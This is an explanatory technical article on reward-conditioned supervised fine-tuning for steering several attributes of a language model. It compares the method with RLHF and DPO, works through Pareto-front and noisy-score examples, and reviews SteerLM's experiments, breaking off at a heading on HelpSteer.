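# Reward-conditioned supervised fine-tuning for controlling several attributes of a language model

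## Background: training one language model for several objectives

Reward-conditioned supervised fine-tuning trains a language model so that users can adjust its answers with numbers. The trainer scores existing responses for attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness or verbosity, writes each response's scores into its prompt, and trains the model to predict the response from that prompt. Users then write the scores they want into their prompts and, if training went well, get responses that match. People often want different things from the same model, and some of those things conflict. This method addresses that problem with less compute than reinforcement learning.

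*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Summarize Romeo and Juliet" as an example. A student preparing for an exam wants a detailed account of the plot, while someone about to watch the play wants two sentences. The prompt doesn't reveal which of them wrote it, so a single model needs another signal that specifies the desired trade-off. The model also needs to have learnt good responses at many different trade-offs, because otherwise it could follow the signal and still write a poor short summary.

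Standard training combines everything people want from a model into one number and trains the model to score highly on it. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, blame this approach for rigid behaviour. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, two of three users prefer response B to response C, and the third prefers C. A single reward trained on these preferences ranks B above C, so the third user's preference is lost. Somebody has to settle such conflicts before training starts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labellers prioritise helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

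### Policy, reward model and the usual objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters.

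Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with given responses. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big].$$

For each token $y_i$ of the given response, the loss penalises the policy for assigning it a low probability after the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<i}$. SFT therefore trains the policy to imitate responses without distinguishing better ones from worse ones, and a policy that perfectly imitates a dataset of mixed quality reproduces that mixture. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. The model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it half of the time.

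A reward model supplies the missing judgement. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$, of which a labeller preferred $y_w$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns scores into a probability of preference,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

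where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferences that labellers actually stated become as probable as possible. If a dataset contains numerical ratings instead of comparisons, a reward model can learn them by ordinary regression, with one output per attribute. Wang and colleagues do this.

Two properties of these scores matter for any method that writes them into a prompt. First, they are noisy. In OpenAI's 2022 work, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, which is close to the best that could be expected given how often the labellers disagreed. Second, scores learnt from pairs have no natural zero. The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt,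 so adding a constant to every score for that prompt does not change the result. A score of 2 may therefore mean different things on different prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

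The first term is the average score of responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate on responses like those in its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the reference can get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

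This objective cannot be differentiated directly because the policy must sample discrete tokens before the reward model can score them. The usual tool is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. In each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model or critic, estimates the expected reward, and the gap between actual and expected reward determines which tokens to make more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, clips the objective so that moving a probability further beyond a set ratio brings no additional gain, which keeps each update small.

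### Several rewards and the Pareto front

With $N$ attributes to optimize there are $N$ rewards, $r_1, \dots, r_N$. The simplest way to bring them back to one is linear scalarization. A user, or the trainer on the user's behalf, picks preference weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, which are non-negative and sum to one, and the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

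A weight sets how much one unit of a reward counts, so its effect depends on the reward's units. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 and harmlessness from 0 to 4, equal weights give them very unequal importance. For this reason, *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales every reward in its dataset to mean zero and standard deviation one.

Suppose a model can write five summaries of Romeo and Juliet, with the following invented scores out of ten. Brevity is the reverse of verbosity, so higher is better in both columns. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three values of $w$, the weight on helpfulness.

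| Summary | Helpfulness | Brevity | $w=0.2$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full essay | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | **7.4** |
| B: tight paragraph | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | **6.5** | 6.8 |
| C: three sentences | 4 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| D: one sentence | 2 | 9 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| E: rambling paragraph | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates E, so nobody who cares about these two attributes should receive E. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because moving from one to another improves one attribute and worsens the other. These four make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Which of them is best depends on the user's preferences, so the user should choose.

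However, weights cannot select all four. A has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is above about 0.71, B when it is between 0.375 and 0.71, and D when it is below 0.375. C never has the highest sum, because it lies inside the straight line from B to D. Yet a user who wants brevity of at least 7 and helpfulness of at least 4 wants exactly C, a request that can be expressed with a pair of target scores but not with weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same problem for a mining firm that has two sites each rich in one mineral and a third that yields some of both. The owner prefers the third in order to please different clients, but no weighted sum may ever select it. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) repeats the warning for language models. Wang and colleagues are less concerned, and hold that sweeping over the weights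 covers a significant part of the front.

How much this matters depends on what one averages over. A language model samples its responses, so a policy can write B half of the time and D the other half. Its average scores are then 4.5 for helpfulness and 7.5 for brevity, both better than C's. Judged by averages, C is no longer on the front, so nothing is lost when the weights fail to select it. But each reader receives either B or D, and neither suits the person who wanted three sentences. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) draws this distinction in general terms: one can average the outcomes and then ask how useful that average is, or ask how useful each outcome is and then average the answers. Comparisons of language models normally plot average scores over a set of test prompts, so the plots don't show compromises within a single response.

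The true front for a real model is also unknown, since nobody can enumerate every policy that some better dataset or algorithm might have produced. Researchers instead plot an empirical front, the curve of average scores that a method reaches as its weights or target scores vary. A method does better when its curve lies further out. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that such a comparison is meaningful only relative to a shared training procedure, and they keep everything else constant when they compare fronts.

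### The price of one run per set of weights

The direct way to trace an empirical front is to choose a set of weights, train a policy on the weighted reward with PPO, and repeat with the next set. Even one run takes a lot of compute and memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists the four models that PPO uses: the policy being trained (the actor), the critic, which is also trained, the frozen reference model and the frozen reward model. According to *OPPO* (2025), generation, scoring and training depend on each other within every step, and a typical run takes hundreds of steps. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes of memory per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 126 GB for SFT and about 280 GB for PPO, excluding memory for intermediate computations.

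Newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) narrow the memory gap. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic, which lowers the survey's figure to about 140 GB. That figure excludes the reward model that a task like summarizing a play still needs. A frozen reward model of the same size would add 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. The memory argument against reinforcement learning is therefore weaker than it was when PPO was the only serious option, but removing the critic doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

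Yang and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, at five settings of the weights on two rewards. This took 1,477 GPU hours, or about 295 per setting. Five settings give only a coarse trade-off curve. Rame and colleagues argue for a fine grid because a small change in preferences can change the best policy substantially. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. At 295 hours each, the 66 settings for three rewards would take about 19,500 GPU hours and produce 66 models to store and switch between as users' preferences change. In their own experiments with three rewards, Yang and colleagues ran this baseline only at equal weights.

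Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, trains one policy per reward from the same starting model, then averages the policies' parameters, weighted by the user's preferences. It needs only one reinforcement-learning run per reward, rather than one per preference setting. In Yang and colleagues' two-reward experiment, this reduced the compute to 623 GPU hours.

### Learning from preference pairs directly

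Rewarded soups still needs PPO, or something like it, for every objective. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the reinforcement learning altogether. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The loss builds on a score that compares the policy with the reference,

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

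and averages over the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The score $s_\theta$ measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. It acts as an implicit reward, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this score in place of a reward model's. Training makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective above if human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no responses during training.

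In this basic form, though, DPO fits a single ordering of responses, and so a single trade-off. A preference pair records which response won but not why. Suppose the student prefers summary A to summary D, and the theatre-goer prefers D to A. If both pairs appear equally often in the dataset, they cancel out, and training does not move the policy towards either summary.

Supervised training can overcome this by putting scores in the prompt. SteerLM uses attribute labels as these scores. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which *Beyond Compromise* (2026) still uses as a baseline, turns preference weights into target scores. Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) replaces the target scores with a direction in which reward should increase. The alternative is to keep a loss on preference pairs and extend DPO to several objectives by changing either the loss or the data.

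## Conditioning a response on the scores it received

Relabelling means writing each response's scores into its prompt. In the format that Yang and colleagues use, each score follows a short text marker for its attribute and has one decimal place. Training then minimizes the usual SFT loss on the relabelled prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid x, \mathbf{r}(x,y), y_{<i}\big)\Big].$$

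Here $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ is the list of scores the response received. Minimizing this loss maximizes $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{r})$ over the dataset.

Poor responses stay in the dataset, paired with their scores. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) explain in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that even a poor attempt at a task is useful for training, because it is a correct example of how to earn the score it received.

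### The distribution that training aims at

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of those responses in the data that carry the scores in the prompt. Bayes' rule splits this distribution into parts:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\; p(\mathbf{r} \mid x, y)}{p_{\text{data}}(\mathbf{r} \mid x)}.$$

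The first factor is how often the response occurs in the data for that prompt, and the second is how likely the response is to receive the scores $\mathbf{r}$. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. If a fixed reward model assigns the scores, the second factor is one for responses with exactly these scores and zero for all others. The ideal policy then produces only responses with these scores, in the same proportions as in the data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same identity for a list of returns, so it holds for several objectives at once.

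The formula does not favour high scores over low ones, so the policy does not learn to maximize any score. Any improvement over the data comes from the user asking for better scores than the average response received.

### An example with four responses

As a new example, suppose the data contain four responses to one prompt, each scored from 1 to 3 on two attributes. The table gives the probability of each response under plain SFT, under two requests to a reward-conditioned policy, and under the KL-penalized objective at two values of $\beta$.

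| Response | Scores | Plain SFT | Request (3,3) | Request 3 on first score | KL-penalized, $\beta=1$ | KL-penalized, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,3) | 40% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| B | (2,2) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 5% |
| C | (3,1) | 20% | 0% | 67% | 17% | 3% |
| D | (3,3) | 10% | 100% | 33% | 23% | 86% |

Plain SFT copies the data, so D appears one time in ten. When the prompt requests (3,3), only D matches, so the policy always returns it. The next column shows a policy trained with only the first score. C and D both match a request for 3, and the policy returns C two times out of three because the data contain twice as much C as D. The prompt doesn't specify the second score, so the policy follows the data, where most responses with a first score of 3 have a poor second score.

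SFT on filtered data can produce exactly the same probabilities. If the trainer keeps only responses with a first score of 3 and runs plain SFT on them, the model also produces C two thirds of the time. But the trainer has to choose the filter beforehand, each new filter requires another model, and the model learns nothing from the discarded responses. A reward-conditioned policy learns all these filtered distributions in one network.

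The KL-penalized objective from the previous section behaves differently. Its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $R$ is the single reward. The table takes the data distribution as the reference policy and the equally weighted average of the two scores as $R$. That average is 2 for A, B and C and 3 for D. At $\beta=1$ the exponential multiplies D's weight relative to the others by about 2.7, which lifts it from 10% to 23%. At $\beta=0.25$ the factor is about 55 and D reaches 86%. It never quite reaches 100%, and A, B and C keep their old proportions because the average cannot tell them apart.

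A reward-conditioned policy can tell them apart, which makes it attractive when there are several objectives. However, it also follows poorly chosen requests. A user who requests (2,2) gets B, although D is better on both attributes.

### How the two distributions are related

Kumar and colleagues derive reward conditioning from the KL-constrained objective itself. Write $z$ for the score of a response. Reweighting by the exponential of the score then factors into two steps:

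$$p^*(y, z \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x, z)\;\cdot\; p_{\text{data}}(z \mid x)\, \exp(z/\beta).$$

One draws a target score from the distribution of scores in the data, tilted towards high values, and then draws a response that has this score. In the example, the average score is 2 in 90% of the data and 3 in the other 10%. At $\beta=1$ the tilt raises the chance of drawing a 3 to 23%. A target of 3 leads to D, and a target of 2 leads to A, B or C in the ratio 4:3:2. Combining the probabilities from both steps gives the $\beta=1$ column of the table. Reward-conditioned SFT learns only how to draw the response, so whoever writes the prompt has to choose the target.

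That choice is hard because the right tilted distribution depends on the prompt. Kumar and colleagues fit one target distribution for all situations for simplicity. A user who types the same target scores into every prompt makes the same simplification, and may ask for scores that no response to a given prompt can earn. Directional Preference Alignment addresses this problem.

The alternative is to train an ordinary, unconditioned policy with the exponential weights in the training loss. Kumar and colleagues expected this to be noisier, since most examples get tiny weights, which shrinks the effective amount of data. But adding exponential weights to their own conditioned policies substantially improved performance on their tasks.

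*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) conditions responses on written feedback instead of numbers. It shows that the conditional distribution is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective whose reward is the log-probability that a response draws the requested feedback. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the data. If feedback only marks answers as correct or incorrect, asking for "correct" also maximizes the share of correct answers.

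*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also describes the usual KL-penalized optimum in Bayesian terms, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(R/\beta)$ in place of a likelihood. The factor $\exp(R/\beta)$ keeps growing as the score rises, whereas with a fixed reward model, the likelihood $p(\mathbf{r}\mid x,y)$ is zero for every response whose scores differ from the requested ones, even if they are higher.

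### From control tasks to language models

Kumar and colleagues trained agents in simulated control tasks, where an agent takes many actions and its return is the sum of the rewards it receives. They gave the agent a target return, relabelled each attempt with the return it actually achieved, and trained the agent on the relabelled attempts. They raised the targets as the data improved. Schmidhuber and others proposed a closely related method, upside-down reinforcement learning, at the same time.

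The best variant conditioned on the advantage, meaning how much better an action did than expected from that situation. It performed about as well as PPO or better, but trailed the strongest algorithms. The simpler variant, which conditioned on the return, did worse, and on fixed datasets it performed about as well as plain imitation. Kumar and colleagues also found that the network used the target much better when the target multiplied its internal activations than when it was just another input. The same may apply to a number in a text prompt, which is also just another input, although a language model is far larger than their network.

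*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) brought in the architecture of language models by training a GPT-style transformer on sequences of states, actions and the return still to come. The training data were fixed, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. At test time, the user sets a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it. *RvS* (2021) later placed this and similar methods in one framework, in which the condition can be a return or a goal to reach.

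Chen and colleagues tested whether Decision Transformer was merely imitating the best part of the data. They compared it with plain imitation models trained on the top 10%, 25% and 40% of the data by return. On most tasks, it was competitive with the best of these. On medium-quality data for a simulated hopping robot, it scored 67.6, against 65.9 for imitating the top 10% and 63.9 for imitating all the data. On a walking robot, it scored 74.0, below both imitating the top 25% (80.9) and imitating all the data (77.3). With plentiful data, conditioning gained little or nothing over imitating a well-chosen subset, but finding the best subset required testing each imitation model in the environment.

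*Quark* (2022) treats a whole response as one action that receives one reward. It sorts responses by reward into five equal groups and puts a token for the group, learnt during training, in front of the prompt. Sampling uses the top group's token, and a KL penalty in the loss discourages the model from drifting away from the original. Lu, Welleck and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with Google's Perspective API scoring toxicity from 0 to 1. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.527 on average for the original model, 0.218 after PPO and 0.196 after Quark. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's by their measure. Quark repeatedly samples new responses from the model during training, so these results don't show how well the method would work with a fixed dataset.

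*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applied the idea to pretraining, using a control token to mark good text. It traced the idea to Kumar and colleagues, Schmidhuber and Decision Transformer.

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the comparison most relevant here. They scored about 100,000 responses with a reward model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways: on only the responses that scored above average (filtering), on all responses weighted exponentially by score, and on all responses with the score in the prompt. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 160 test prompts out of ten. The conditioned model averaged 7.06, a PPO model 7.02, plain SFT 6.45, filtering 6.05 and exponential weighting 5.62. Human rankings also put the conditioned model level with PPO and ahead of the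 rest.

This result is encouraging for conditioning, but it is weaker evidence about the rival methods. Hu and colleagues set $\beta=5$ on standardized scores, most of which lay between −2.5 and 2.5. A response at the top of that range therefore got only about 2.7 times the weight of one at the bottom. Their dataset also included both responses from each preference pair, so the weighted model probably learnt much from rejected answers. It might have done much better with a smaller $\beta$.

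The judges also cared mostly about detail and tone. The human reviewers did not assess truthfulness, and one published example suggests that GPT-4 didn't check it closely either. The question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditioned model answered 200 million and cited a report, while the PPO model answered 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. At least one of these answers is badly wrong, but GPT-4 gave the conditioned model's answer a 9 and the PPO model's a 7.

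### When a request is met

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the method can guarantee. They first assume unlimited data and a perfect network, and ask how far the average return can fall short of the requested one. Their result needs three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, the data contain the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
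- **Near-determinism.** The same action in the same situation gives the same reward and next situation, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the request falls by the reward just earned.

With $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2.$$

If nothing is random, the shortfall is zero. If the requested return is also the best achievable, the policy is optimal. Standard reinforcement learning based on dynamic programming, which estimates the value of individual steps, doesn't require near-determinism or knowing in advance which return to request.

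Text fits these assumptions better than robotics does. If a response is one action, $H$ is 1 and consistency holds automatically, because there is no later step. A fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, so $\epsilon$ is zero as long as that score is the only objective. The single step also removes the worst case in the paper, where the number of attempts needed to see a good return grows exponentially with the number of steps.

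Treating a response as one action hides a limitation, though. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned policies cannot in general stitch together the good beginning of one attempt and the good ending of another. The same applies to text. If one essay has a fine opening and a weak conclusion and another has the reverse, neither has a high total score, and the ideal conditional distribution does not contain the essay that combines their good halves. A real network might still write that essay, but only by generalizing beyond what the training objective requires.

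With limited data, the network also makes errors. Let $L$ be its average error, measured as a KL divergence over the returns that occur in the data. For a single step, and if users' prompts resemble the training prompts, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the additional loss by $\sqrt{2L}/\alpha$. The bound divides by $\alpha$ because a network can do badly on a rare score with little effect on its average error. It also shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and results may be better in practice.

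### Noisy scores and lucky responses

Near-determinism fails when the scores are human ratings, because labellers often disagree. The same response can get a high rating from one person and a low one from another.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example in which conditioning on a high reward leads to a bad choice. One option always earns 0.9. The other earns 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, and the data contain both equally often. A model asked for a reward of 1 always picks the second option, because only that option has ever earned 1, and so earns 0.1 on average.

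Requesting 0.9 would fix this case, but in another of their examples no request helps. A good option makes up 10% of the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while a bad one makes up the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time, so each accounts for half of all successes. A policy asked for success imitates all of these successes, including the lucky ones, so it picks the two options equally often and succeeds half of the time. Always picking the good option would succeed 90% of the time.

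The same happens to the four responses from before if labellers mistakenly give (3,3) to one in ten copies of A, B and C. A model asked for (3,3) then returns D only 53% of the time. If D made up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the model would return D only 9% of the time. Noise affects rare scores most, and the high scores that users want tend to be rare.

Relabelling with a reward model reduces the effect of labellers' random mistakes, because the model learns from many ratings and its score reflects how people usually rate such a response. But the reward model's own mistakes are systematic. If it overrates long answers, requesting the highest score will favour long answers, and measuring the results with the same reward model will make the method look successful.

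### Requests that the data do not cover

In the four-response example, no training example has the scores (3,4), so the numerator and denominator of the Bayes formula are both zero for that request. The loss is the same whatever the network does with these scores, so its output depends on how it extrapolates from other requests. The combination (3,2) is also missing, even though it lies between C and D. Given that request, the network might produce a mixture of C and D or a new response that does score (3,2), and the training data doesn't determine which.

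Gaps like these are normal. Standardized scores from −2.5 to 2.5 with one decimal place can take 51 values. Two attributes give 2,601 combinations and three give 132,651, which is more than the number of responses in Hu and colleagues' dataset. Most datasets also hold only a few responses per prompt, so nobody can check coverage for each one. The method relies on the network generalizing from one prompt or score to similar ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues see this as the method's main possible advantage over filtering, since the network can still learn something about high-scored examples from low-scored ones, though it then has more to learn.

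Training responses are also scarce at the scores users would want. In a widely used set of dialogues from Anthropic, Yang and colleagues found that most responses had scores close to average and few were near the Pareto front. Rewards-in-Context therefore adds newly generated responses near the front. Quark uses ranks, so a request for the top fifth always matches some of the training data. But Lu and colleagues rank responses to all prompts together, so a difficult prompt may still have no response in the top group.

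Extrapolation can work. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0 in their evaluation, about twice as high as most of the training scores, because they found it the better choice, and the model matched PPO at this setting. When asked how to improve one's time management, the model gave a sensible list of steps at 5.0 but produced a request for Python code to compute differential equations at −5.0. They acknowledge that their framework does not deal with inputs outside the range of the data. Kumar and colleagues also wrote that their policies might sometimes generalize to returns higher than any in the data and sometimes not.

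A related method has a guarantee for values between those used in training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, condition a policy on how strongly it should avoid rare harmful outputs, and train it with policy gradients instead of SFT. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result at every trained risk level, it is within $\varepsilon + 2Lh$ at the levels in between, where $h$ is the largest gap between neighbouring trained levels and $L$ is a constant from their smoothness assumptions. The same smoothness can't be assumed for target scores, because a small change in the requested scores can call for a completely different response, as it does between C and D. The bound also doesn't cover requests beyond the trained range.

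## SteerLM: attribute labels in the prompt

Most early work on reward conditioning used a single score. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used seven at once to train general-purpose chat models. They work at NVIDIA and offered the method as an easier alternative to RLHF that also lets users change the trade-off. Each response in their training data has a label string such as this one:

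`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

Each attribute gets an integer from 0 to 9. The language model processes the string as ordinary text, so a user who dislikes jokes can change `humor:9` to `humor:0` and leave the rest as it is.

### The four steps

The labels start with people. Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, has 13 human ratings for each response. Dong and colleagues chose seven of them and left out those that nobody would want to turn up, such as hate speech. They then trained an attribute prediction model, which takes the place of a reward model. It is a language model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and writes the label string $v$ token by token. Its loss is

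$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\psi(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})\Big].$$

Volunteers rated each response on an absolute scale, so a 6 for quality should mean about the same on every prompt, which isn't true of scores learnt from preference pairs.

In the second step, the prediction model labels the training data, always choosing the most probable token. It can label datasets that have no ratings, such as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels also replace the human ratings in Open Assistant. Dong and colleagues expected this to even out differences between strict and lenient volunteers.

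The third step, conditional fine-tuning, trains a new copy of the base model on the relabelled data. It uses the reward-conditioned SFT loss from the previous section, with the predicted labels $v$ replacing the scores $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$. In a conversation with several replies, each reply has its own label string in front of it.

Dong and colleagues deliberately kept low-quality responses in the data. The model learns what a 2 looks like from examples such as a rambling answer marked `quality:2`, so it should not produce a similar answer when a user asks for a 9.

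The fourth step, which Dong and colleagues call bootstrapping, adds the model's own responses to the training data. They list every combination of labels that occurs in the training data and keep those with a quality of 9. For each training prompt, they draw combinations at random from this list, and the model writes several responses. The prediction model then scores these responses, and the policy trains on them with the same loss as in the third step. The training prompt contains the predicted labels, not the requested ones, so a response requested at quality 9 but scored 7 is labeled 7. Although every requested combination occurs somewhere in the data, it may be unattainable for a particular prompt. Directional Preference Alignment discusses this objection.

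### The first experiments

The training set contained all 48,800 released Open Assistant conversations, 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, and 910 short exchanges about the model's identity. Dong and colleagues trained a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and Llama 2 13B.

Dong and colleagues tested the 43B and 13B models on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 single-turn prompts that range from general knowledge to coding. For every SteerLM answer, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. GPT-4 rated each answer side by side with one from ChatGPT 3.5, giving both a score from 1 to 10. Because the order of the answers can affect the ratings, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The 43B model scored 655.75 in total, against 629.25 for ChatGPT 3.5. The 13B model also scored higher than ChatGPT 3.5, with 634 against 617.75.

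The 43B model's lead is a third of a point per answer. ChatGPT 3.5's own total varied by more than this lead, from 617.75 to 665.25, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 rated alongside ChatGPT's, so totals from different pairings are hard to compare. The lead may also partly reflect length, since Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. The 43B model's answers averaged 1,906 characters and ChatGPT 3.5's averaged 1,193.

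They also asked twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background to rank answers from SteerLM's 43B model, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco 65B, an open model trained by plain SFT. The volunteers did not know which model had written which answer. Dong and colleagues converted the rankings to Elo ratings, which predict how often one model would beat another. SteerLM got 1040, ChatGPT 3.5 got 981 and Guanaco got 977, so SteerLM would be expected to beat ChatGPT 3.5 about 59% of the time. The 95% intervals for those two models overlap widely, at 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT 3.5.

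SteerLM led its closest rival by 59 Elo points with human judges and by 74 with GPT-4. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's preference for longer responses had only a slight effect. That follows only if human judges don't also prefer longer responses, and they may well do so.

A test like this can show that a model trained only by SFT was roughly as good as ChatGPT 3.5 on open-ended English questions in 2023, but 80 prompts are too few to reliably rank models this close. It also provides little evidence about steering, since every answer used the same labels.

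The benchmark is more useful for large differences, such as those in the ablation, where Dong and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives each 43B model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's total in the same comparison.

| Training recipe | Share of ChatGPT 3.5's total |
|---|---|
| SFT on Open Assistant without labels | 79.7% |
| Adding human labels | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the 3,400 best-rated responses | 98.1% |
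| Using predicted labels | 102.7% |
| Adding HH-RLHF and the identity data | 103.7% |
| Adding bootstrapping | 104.2% |

Labels alone account for 16.5 of the 24.5 percentage points gained. An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 80 prompts, though longer answers may have contributed to it. Predicted labels added 4.6 points, which supports the idea that human ratings are noisy and that a model can reduce the noise. Bootstrapping added only 0.5 points. Results varied by about 0.2% in either direction when GPT-4 judged the same answers again, and could easily have varied more with a new training run.

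In the ablation with human labels, fine-tuning on only the 3,400 top-rated responses worked better than using the whole dataset, which is some evidence against keeping poor responses. The ablation has no matching comparison for predicted labels, so it doesn't show how much the poor responses contributed to the final model. The comparison with Guanaco, which was trained only on the best Open Assistant responses, doesn't show this either, because Guanaco had a different base model.

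Dong and colleagues tested steering in a separate, smaller experiment. They took 100 prompts from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers and measured the toxicity of the model's replies with the Perspective API, which gives scores from 0 to 1. Average toxicity was 0.063 with the toxicity label set to 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. It rose with each increase in the label, but by only 0.041 in total. Dong and colleagues suggest that developers could use this control for game characters or safety testing and withhold it from ordinary users.

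SteerLM tests the humour label on two prompts. Asked for a joke, the model told one at `humor:9` but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or below. Asked about a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, at 6 it added a remark about brushing one's teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" These examples show that the label has an effect, but they are too few to show how reliable it is.

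### Better labels: HelpSteer

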